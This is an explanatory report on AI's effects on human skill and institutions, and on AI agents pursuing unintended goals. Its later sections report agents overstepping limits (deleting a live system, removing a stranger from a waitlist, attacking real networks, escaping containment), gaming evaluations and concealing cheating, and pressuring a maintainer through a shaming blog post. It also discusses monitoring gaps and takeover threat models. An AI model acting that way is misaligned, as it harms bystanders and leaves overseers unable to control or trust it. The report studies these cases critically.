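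Researchers call the loss of ability deskilling. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines it as people making worse decisions without an algorithm than they would have made if they had never used it. Comparing people with their own past wouldn't isolate the algorithm's effect, because people also change with age and experience. The definition also covers a trainee who never learned a skill because AI always did the work. It depends only on results, so it doesn't distinguish less ability from less effort.

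### Did Polish doctors lose their skill?

The best-known evidence of deskilling at work comes from four medical centres in Poland, which introduced software of this kind in late 2021. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared only examinations that doctors did without the software, in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 19 doctors averaged 28 years' experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

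The study did not randomly assign these doctors to use AI, so something else may have caused the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The patients also differed, but one difference should have raised the rate, since the later group included more men, who have adenomas more often.

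Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues' conclusion, as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, allows for this because it refers to an effect on "endoscopist behaviour". In a separate experiment that Zhou describes, doctors' eyes moved over less of the picture when such software was on.

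A Norwegian trial supports the idea that habits changed. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI software, while they used it, and after they stopped. Less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% afterwards. For experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using the software.

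Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If that is right, the decline may fade once people work without AI for a while. But the Norwegian trial could have missed a real loss. Its experienced doctors gained nothing from the software and may never have relied on it. The others had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a decline, and some of them performed very few examinations during that phase.

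### Trials with students and programmers

Researchers have also run randomised trials, though most last less than an hour. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three. In the first, American adults worked through 12 fraction problems, some alone and others with a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The second trial repeated this with a better design, and the third used reading comprehension instead of fractions.

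In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior programmers a task that required an unfamiliar code library. Half had an AI assistant, and all took a quiz afterwards. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a technical topic such as gene editing and write an essay about it. Some could use ChatGPT while they studied, but nobody could use it in the tests.

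| Trial | Score of those who had worked without AI | Score of those who had been offered AI | Time of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, first trial | 74% | 57% | Immediately |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, second trial | 77% | 71% | Immediately |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 89% | 76% | Immediately |
| Shen and Tamkin, programming | 67% | 50% | Minutes later |
| Contractor and Reyes, technical topics | 56% | 64% | Immediately |
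| Contractor and Reyes, technical topics | 50% | 54% | A week later |

The gap of 17 percentage points in Liu and colleagues' first trial is partly misleading. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers. Weak participants therefore stayed in the AI group but were dropped from the other group, which shrank from 163 people to 120. In the second trial, they tested everyone without AI at the start, and the gap fell to 6 points, which is the better estimate for fractions.

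Differences in effort may explain some of the remaining gap. People could skip problems, and their pay did not depend on their answers. In the reading trial, participants who had lost the chatbot skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% for the others. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a loss of persistence, and suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take. Participants may also have been annoyed at losing the chatbot, an effect that could wear off by the next day.

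Some people learned more with AI, including Contractor and Reyes's students. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that less-educated participants kept a modest advantage on a follow-up task right after losing AI. The studies' results are more consistent once we consider how people used AI. Contractor and Reyes's students mostly asked ChatGPT to explain things, and the few who had it do the work for them had lost their advantage in essay quality a week later. In Liu and colleagues' second trial, people who asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. In Anthropic's account of the programming trial, programmers who left the coding or debugging to the AI averaged less than 40% on the quiz, while those who used it to understand the code averaged at least 65%.

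People chose these ways of using AI, so the better learners may have been more interested to begin with. Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning the type of help in a trial with about 1,000 high-school students. Fan (2026) reports in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in the later exam. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice results by 127%, with no detectable harm in the exam.

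### What short trials leave open

In most of these trials, people with AI missed some practice that the others got, so the results can show that they learned less, but not that they lost something they already knew. An immediate test also can't show how long the difference lasts. The longest gap between learning and testing in Fan's review is 45 days, in a trial of 120 people by Barcaui (2025). Those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test. This is evidence that the difference in learning can last for weeks, but it doesn't show how years of use affect an expert.

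*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), a small study of essay writing, became famous because it seemed to show the damage in the brain. In the study, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. Over three sessions, ChatGPT users had the weakest connections between brain regions and were worst at quoting their own essays. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session and switched methods, and those who now had to write without ChatGPT did not fully catch up.

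Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the study would have needed about 159 people for a reliable result. They found that it reports one result of the fourth session in opposite directions in two places. They also note that search-engine users were as good at quoting their essays as people who had no help, which doesn't fit the claim that relying more on tools builds up a "cognitive debt". Weaker brain connectivity can reflect lower motivation or a different strategy, and people can be expected to remember less of an essay they did not write.

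To measure lasting skill loss, researchers would have to randomly assign some people who already have a skill to months of AI use, and test everyone, including those not assigned, without AI several times. Repeated tests would show whether people recover once they practice again. Fan concludes that no existing study supports a claim about whole populations in either direction, because the studies that test people without AI are small and the large datasets record only how people use AI.

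### The calculator objection

Most adults have become slow at long division, but hardly anyone minds, because calculators are cheap and accurate and let people do far more arithmetic than their grandparents could. If control means reliably achieving one's goals, then losing a skill to AI is likewise no loss of control, as long as the tool is reliable and people can do more overall. A hospital's goal is to find growths, for example, and it does not matter to the patient whether the doctor or the software notices them first.

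The objection can hold even if some deskilling is real. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it, a gain of 8 percentage points. Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital gains those 8 points with the software on and loses the 6 points seen in Poland with it off. It would find adenomas in more patients overall if it used the software for more than 43% of them. But Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some doctors in the comparison groups of such trials may already have lost skill through using AI. If that accounted for 6 of the 8 points, the true gain would be only 2, and the hospital would need to use the software for more than 75% of patients to benefit.

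A calculator also almost never makes a mistake, so nobody needs to be good at division to check it. But programmers need to check the code an AI system writes, and in Shen and Tamkin's trial, the group that used AI fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors in code. If the same happens over a career, AI would weaken the skill people need to supervise it. In that case, the objection holds only if the AI's errors are rare or harmless, or if something else catches them.

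Calculators also keep working when the internet fails, and no supplier can withdraw them or raise their price. An AI service can stop for all its users at once, so people who depend on a few suppliers may lose the tool at the same time as everyone else. How much this matters depends on how long the work can wait. An emergency ward needs staff who can work without the tool that night, whereas a marketing department can write its newsletter the next day.

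Liu and colleagues add that some skills are needed to learn others. A child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even if a machine can do both. This is a good reason to restrict AI in some lessons, but a weaker reason to restrict it for adults who learned the basics long ago. AI may also leave people with only the hardest cases. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators of an automated plant have to take over when something unusual happens, but get little practice because the machine does the ordinary work.

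### Klarna's return to human staff

An organisation can lose capacity without any employee losing a skill, if it lets employees go. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always speak to a person.

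Klarna kept the assistant and said later in 2025 that it was doing the work of more than 800 agents, so the case doesn't show that AI failed at customer service. It fits the narrower conclusion that a company whose software handles most requests well can still have too few people for the rest. The evidence is thin because it consists mainly of Klarna's own statements. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reasons to sound efficient at first and attentive to customers later.

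The company could change course fairly easily, because many people can do customer-service work and training is quick. A hospital that stopped training radiologists would need years to replace them. The calculator objection is therefore safest to accept where an organisation can rebuild the lost ability before it is likely to need it. This is one argument for handing over work in reversible stages.

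### When more arrives than people can handle

AI greatly reduces the effort of writing something, but it does not reduce the effort a person needs to read it carefully by as much. The effort of writing used to limit how much people submitted and discourage those who were not serious. For example, an office that can decide 100 grant applications a week might start receiving 180 once applicants use AI. The staff work as well as before, but the backlog grows by 80 a week. After ten weeks, 800 applications are waiting, and a new applicant must wait about eight weeks for a decision.

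The staff could keep up by spending only 56% as long on each application. No backlog would appear, and the office's statistics would look excellent. Managers can tell from a growing queue that something is wrong, but they may not notice that decisions are being hurried.

Academic publishing shows both effects. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, received 12,343 papers in 2023 and 21,575 in 2025. AI is only part of the reason, since the field was growing quickly anyway, and many of the extra papers may be good. But every paper needs reviewers, and some reviewers now use AI too. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI had written 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another large AI conference. An author may then get an answer on time even though no expert has thought about the paper.

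The best-documented problem with AI in court is that lawyers and litigants cite cases that an AI system made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, had collected several hundred such incidents from around the world by the end of 2025. A clerk can find a false citation in minutes, but an expert may need days to identify a fake video. In September 2025 a judge in California dismissed a housing dispute, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted an AI-generated video of a witness. Cases like this show that people submit fake evidence, but not that there is enough of it to overwhelm the courts. The committee that drafts America's federal rules of evidence prepared a rule on deepfakes in 2025 but held it back, partly because judges had seen so few deepfakes.

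### A company that doubled its code

Software is the best place to test these worries because companies record every code change and who approved it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 78% of 239 code reviewers said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. Respondents also complained of low-effort submissions from newcomers. But a survey of reviewers can't show whether the software got worse.

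*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly code changes per active developer rose from 21 to 44. The typical change grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The paper's cautious estimate is that AI itself raised output by 46%, with the rest of the increase due to company-wide changes.

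The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is strong evidence against the idea that a large amount of AI-written code must quickly break a company's software. Unlike the office with the 80 extra applications, the company found a way to handle the code it received.

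It did so mainly by having people look at less of the code:

| Review of code changes | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment on it | About 39% | About 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | About 19% | About 84% |

The total number of changes had roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern at other companies. In a sample of 224 organisations, the number of comments people wrote per thousand lines of code fell between early 2024 and June 2026, to 36% of its earlier level for changes that used AI and 46% for the others.

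Fewer comments are not necessarily a bad sign, because an AI reviewer may already have caught the obvious mistakes. But a reversal rate only counts problems that someone noticed soon enough and considered serious enough to undo the change. He and colleagues acknowledge that it misses many defects and hard-to-maintain code, and that they cannot rule out a loss of quality. The company also had unusually good conditions, with many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools. The gain in output was small and not statistically significant in older parts of its code.

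Too much AI output can also lead to lost skills. Programmers learn how their company's software works partly by reviewing code, so a team that approves changes without reading them learns less about it. If the AI reviewers then miss a serious fault, fewer people will know where to look for it.

### Keeping skills in use

The most direct remedy for lost skills is to do some of the work without AI. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, calls this straightforward in principle, since it only restores the practice that AI displaced. The American aviation regulator has encouraged something similar since 2013, asking airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Nobody knows how much practice a doctor or programmer would need. Practising without AI also takes time, and if AI helps doctors find more growths, patients examined without it get worse care. Doctors could practise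 on recorded examinations instead, but they wouldn't get practice at moving the camera.

Another approach is to change how people use AI. *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators* (Randazzo and colleagues, 2025) observed 244 management consultants who used AI on a business problem. About 60% worked back and forth with it throughout, and the paper argues that they became better at using AI. About 14% kept charge of the work and used AI only for parts of it, which deepened their own business expertise. The remaining 27% or so handed over the whole task and built neither kind of skill. These conclusions about skill rest on what the consultants did during the task, not on a later test without AI. The consultants also chose how to work, so managers who ordered everyone to work like the 14% might not get the same benefit.

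*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to encourage people to ask a chatbot for less help. In the study, 704 people practised fraction problems, most of them with a chatbot that gave the full answer only on request. Some regularly saw how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. This feedback roughly halved their odds of asking for a full answer and raised their odds of solving a problem in a later test by about half. Others earned ten points for solving a problem with little or no help but only one if they had asked for the answer. The points made no detectable difference.

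The feedback has the advantage of taking nothing away from people. A chatbot that refuses to give answers can discourage weaker learners, while others get the answer elsewhere. But Maier and colleagues' participants had come to practise fractions and had no other work to finish. An employee with a deadline may read the same message and still ask for the answer, so her employer would also have to give her time to learn.

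### Filters, rules and costs for senders

An office with too much to read can install a filter. Suppose that 80 of the 180 weekly applications in the illustrative office are worthless. A filter that removes 90% of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the 100 genuine ones leaves 103, so the backlog still grows, but only by three a week. The filter also turns away five genuine applicants every week, who may never learn why. Software that looks for AI-written text would be a poor filter, because a good application may be written with AI. Such software can also be unfair. Liang and colleagues (2023) found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers.

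Organisations can also restrict what people can submit. In October 2025 arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, stopped accepting review articles and opinion papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. It was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than lists of other papers. The rule saves work for arXiv's volunteers but passes some of it to journals and conferences, which also have too many papers. It also delays good work, and is hardest on researchers who haven't published before.

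Charging senders works differently, because it makes up for some of the effort that AI removed. IJCAI, another AI conference, introduced a fee of $100 a paper for 2026 and exempted papers whose authors had submitted nothing else. Someone with ten papers now has to think about which are worth the fee. However, rich laboratories will hardly notice it, while a student with two good papers may. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, removed a reward instead. In January 2026 they stopped paying for reports of security flaws, after people had sent them many worthless AI-written ones. This also gives honest experts less reason to look for real flaws.

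Courts and benefit offices have less freedom to use such measures, because people have a right to be heard there. A fee on appeals would deter a poor claimant with a good case before it deterred a company that files thousands of claims. A court can fine lawyers who cite invented cases, which penalises the people responsible for the problem. It could also demand more proof of where a doubtful video came from, but a tenant whose only evidence is a clip from a neighbour may be unable to provide it.

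## AI systems that pursue goals their users did not intend

AI-written applications can overwhelm an office even if every AI tool does exactly what its user asks. AI systems also do things nobody asked for, which matters more when they are agents that can send messages, delete files or spend money. Here, an agent pursues a goal if its actions lead towards some outcome in many different situations, as a chess program's moves lead towards checkmate, whether or not it wants anything.

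### How a delegated goal goes wrong

People who delegate a goal often replace it with something easier to measure, which researchers call a proxy. In 2016, OpenAI trained an AI system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and rewarded it for scoring points. Human players who want to win collect points along the course, so the score seemed a fair measure of racing well. The system found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

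Other failures break norms that nobody thought to state. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes an Australian gym member whose AI agent removed someone else from the waiting list for a popular class, so that its user got a place. The user did not know the agent was doing this, and the agent could not put the other person back. Few people would think to write a rule against this, because they would expect any human assistant to know not to do it.

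Training can also produce the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. It had learned to go right, and the mistake did not show during training because going right had always led to the coin.

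An agent may also exceed its authority by taking a step towards the right goal without permission. The gym agent arguably did this too, so these failures overlap, but they need different fixes. A better measure helps with a bad proxy, and more varied training might have taught the game-playing agent to look for the coin. Neither fix would stop an agent from using permissions it should never have been given.

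### A benefits office and an airline

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how a poor proxy can harm people. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which childcare benefit applications its officials should check. The authority wanted to stop fraud and error, but the model scored applications using features associated with past incorrect applications, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no explanation of the score. The results of these checks can also seem to confirm such a model's scores, because officials who check more foreign applicants will find more of their mistakes.

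Officials treated small errors as fraud and demanded the whole benefit back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. This affected tens of thousands of parents, many of whom fell deeply into debt, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The repayments came from a harsh reading of the law, which officials applied and courts upheld for years, and not from the model. In some investigations, officials stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected one childcare agency. A model without the nationality feature would have been fairer, but the same repayment rule would still have put other families deeply into debt.

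Air Canada's chatbot made a promise the airline had not authorised. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked it about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could claim the reduction up to 90 days after his ticket was issued. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

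Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told a customer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the argument. The chatbot may have just made an error, and nothing in the case suggests that it was pursuing a goal of its own. Still, the airline had lost some control over the commitments it made to customers, who had no reason to trust the chatbot less than the rest of its website.

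### Amazon and the Kiro outage

Kiro is an AI coding agent made by Amazon. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed employees, that Amazon's engineers had let Kiro change one of the company's own cloud systems in mid-December 2025. The agent decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, and a 13-hour interruption followed.

Amazon published a reply blaming user error. It said that someone had misconfigured the access controls, which gave the engineer involved broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or a manual change. Amazon also described the event as extremely limited. It affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. The company later added safeguards, including a required review by a colleague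 before anyone gets access to live systems.

These accounts are compatible. The permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. A human engineer with the same access could have done the same, though most would hesitate to delete a live system to fix it. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the permissions. Without seeing the instructions the engineers gave Kiro, outsiders cannot tell whether it broke a rule, failed to follow an unstated norm or did roughly what it was told.

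### Where the comparison with employees fails

Economists have long studied a similar problem between people. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Jensen and Meckling describe a principal, such as a company's owner, who hires an agent, such as a manager, to make some decisions. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The principal can pay for monitoring and incentives, but some loss remains. A well-run firm stops adding checks when the next one would cost more than the harm it prevents, so it tolerates some misalignment. The same reasoning applies to a firm that uses AI agents.

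The comparison between an AI system and an employee fails when it comes to their goals. An employer knows that most employees care about pay, free time and their reputation, and can design a contract accordingly. An AI system's goals come from its training, and its developers cannot simply look them up. It also has no salary or career to lose. If it causes damage, the law holds a person or a company responsible, as the tribunal did with Air Canada.

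Contracts leave much unsaid. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) points out that employees fill the gaps from law, custom and a sense of what other people would accept. An AI system does this only as far as its training has taught it to. Copies of a model are also much more alike than employees are, so a hundred copies may all make the same mistake, whereas in an office of a hundred clerks, one may refuse a bad order or tell a journalist about it.

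In some ways an employer has more power over an AI agent than over a person. The employer can record every step the agent takes, repeat a test thousands of times and replace the model overnight. These advantages are considerable, but they depend on the agent behaving the same way in tests as it does at work.

### What 698 incidents can show

The Loss of Control Observatory counts its incidents from posts on X. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected about 3.4 million posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI along with some sign of misbehaviour or surprise, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. An AI model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420.

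A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, then gave each remaining post a score out of nine for evidence of scheming, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Posts that showed only misalignment or only covert behaviour could also count. After the researchers removed duplicates and experiments from the 895 posts that scored five or more, 698 incidents remained.

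Of these incidents, 516 (74%) scored five, near the bottom of the range. Another 152 scored six, 29 scored seven and none scored nine. A score of five means that scheming or something related to it is more plausible than an innocent explanation, but that the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful.

The only incident to score eight involved matplotlib, a popular code library for drawing graphs. An AI agent submitted a change to the library, and a volunteer named Scott Shambaugh turned it down. The agent then published a blog post shaming him. Its owner later released the agent's instructions, which were not designed to produce such an attack. In effect, an agent that was supposed to get its code accepted had found that it could put pressure on the person who decides.

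Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the scoring on 52 posts. The model's agreement with the human verdict was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two human reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.70. This is a good result, but 52 posts are too few to detect a small error rate, which matters when almost every post is irrelevant. If the model wrongly passed one irrelevant post in 500, about 365 of the 895 would be false alarms.

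The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so growth in complaints about AI does not fully explain the increase. But people may have been using agents much more, or posting more screenshots of them after a few cases became famous.

To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how many tasks agents carried out. Suppose people gave agents 10 million tasks in the first month and 100 million in the last. The rate would have fallen from 6.5 incidents per million tasks to 3.2, even though the count nearly quintupled. If the number of tasks had stayed the same, the rate would have risen as fast as the count. Researchers cannot tell from the posts which case is closer to the truth.

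The count also leaves out a great deal, because it includes only behaviour that someone noticed, recognised as unusual and posted publicly on X. Covert behaviour that succeeds is the least likely to be included. Most of the 2026 cases came from software developers, who are better placed to spot and report unusual behaviour than, say, a pensioner using an AI agent to pay bills.

Later figures are higher in total but don't rise steadily. Eastern Eye reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 in the year so far. June's count must therefore have been well below the 319 incidents of February and March, unless the Observatory changed how it counts. Most incidents did no significant harm, though a growing share fell into the more severe categories.

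Other databases have the same difficulty. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026, including a large group from Kosovo. That group was large because Atherton had read about fake election videos there and looked for earlier cases, not because Kosovo had an unusual number of AI incidents.

AI companies can better estimate how often such incidents happen, because they also hold records of uneventful runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found no others as serious in a scan of about 481 million transcripts, or roughly one in 120 million. But most of those transcripts offered little opportunity for such an incident. Anthropic's first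 scan had covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That is one in 47,000, more than 2,500 times the rate in the larger scan.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The most serious known case began in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the first thematic brief from the UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes how agents got past network restrictions between May and July 2026. They communicated between runs that were supposed to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person directed the individual steps.

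Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. One investigator called it "a major warning shot" in a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence.

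In UNECA's *Key risk factors for AI loss of control came together* (2026), a press release about the brief, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, names three conditions that came together in this case: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In Anthropic's four incidents, the misaligned goal is much harder to find. According to Claude's instructions, it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had connected the test to the open internet by mistake. Claude attacked real systems while carrying out a task that would have been legitimate in the simulation.

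The press release calls neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson of the OpenAI incident, but the panel is more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Poor security does not explain why agents tried to hide that they had cheated, so better barriers alone would not solve the problem.

The panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could consider, but made no recommendations. It concluded that people's success in stopping these agents doesn't show that they could stop more capable ones. A sceptic could accept this conclusion, since the incident doesn't show that people would fail either.

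### From misbehaving agents to catastrophe

AI systems that pursue unintended goals could cause a catastrophe only if four conditions are met. AI agents must become capable enough to overcome people's defences, and some of them must have goals that conflict with what people want. Those agents must also get the opportunity to act on their goals when the stakes are high, and people must fail to correct them in time.

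Because the argument needs all of its premises to be true, its conclusion is less likely than any single premise. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022) divides a similar argument into six steps and estimates how likely each is if the earlier ones are true. The estimates range from 40% to 95% and multiply to about 5% by 2070. Carlsmith later raised his overall figure to more than 10%. The method lets people see exactly where they disagree, but its precision can mislead. Somebody who treats the premises as unrelated will underestimate the overall probability, because a rapid advance in AI could make several of them true at once.

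**Capability.** An agent can be poor at office work and very good at breaking into computers, as OpenAI's agents were. This weakens the sceptics' argument that an agent that can't stay on track in a long office project could not take over a country. Their argument also gets weaker as agents improve, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite evidence that the length of the tasks agents can complete is growing exponentially. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also argue that capability is different from power, because what a system can do in the world depends on the access people give it. This objection still holds, but it concerns opportunity rather than capability.

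**Conflicting goals.** The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that agents with very different final goals would have reason to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. An agent told to make paper clips can make more of them if it has more money and nobody switches it off. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) questions much of the evidence that today's models behave this way. It compares this evidence with 1970s research on teaching language to apes, in which scientists read too much into striking anecdotes. Many experiments also push a model towards bad behaviour, so they show what it can do but not what it tends to do.

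Part of this criticism does not apply to the incidents of 2026, because nobody set up the gym's waiting list or the matplotlib library as a test of scheming. But those incidents mostly involve agents using unacceptable means to reach ordinary goals. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents were trying to do well in an evaluation. Bostrom's point is that an agent that cheats to get a high score might, if it were more capable, seize whatever it needs to get one. But it might also just keep cheating on tests. So far, only argument supports the prediction that cheating would escalate this way, and this is where reasonable people disagree most.

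Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. A system that takes its instructions too literally would therefore fail early and never be put in charge of a power grid. This argument works well against concerns about such systems, but less well against the possibility of a system that behaves well because it recognises a test. OpenAI's agents also did their damage during training and evaluation, before a customer could have rejected them.

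People stopped those agents, and companies responded to the warning. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing down some training to improve safety. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by late September, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. Sceptics can reasonably take this as evidence that society notices and fixes small failures before large ones happen.

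But people can only correct what they notice. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company did not find it until August, after a first search had missed it. Parekh also quotes an Axios report that the leading companies were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, far more than the public knew about. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do. A seven-month delay is tolerable if the damage is small and reversible, but it would not be if the agent had been working in a weapons system. Any delay would be worse if the agent resisted being switched off.

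### METR's review of Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models Anthropic had by 15 July. It argues that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment it considers more likely, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such pervasive misalignment did exist, the report finds it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in February, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) notes.

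Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than the published evidence suggested.

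The review was relatively brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. METR had much fuller access for a second review, of the risks of AI systems doing AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

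A conclusion that relies on a model's limited capabilities has to be reassessed for each more capable model. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that capabilities may change suddenly as models grow and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Outsiders cannot settle these questions by checking the company's figures. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to pass that kind of test.

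### What tighter limits cost

One response is to let agents do less. Amazon's engineers could have denied Kiro permission to delete anything, and the gym member could have let the agent read the booking page but not change it. Either limit would have prevented the harm, but it would also have made the agent less useful, because there is often a trade-off between capacity and alignment.

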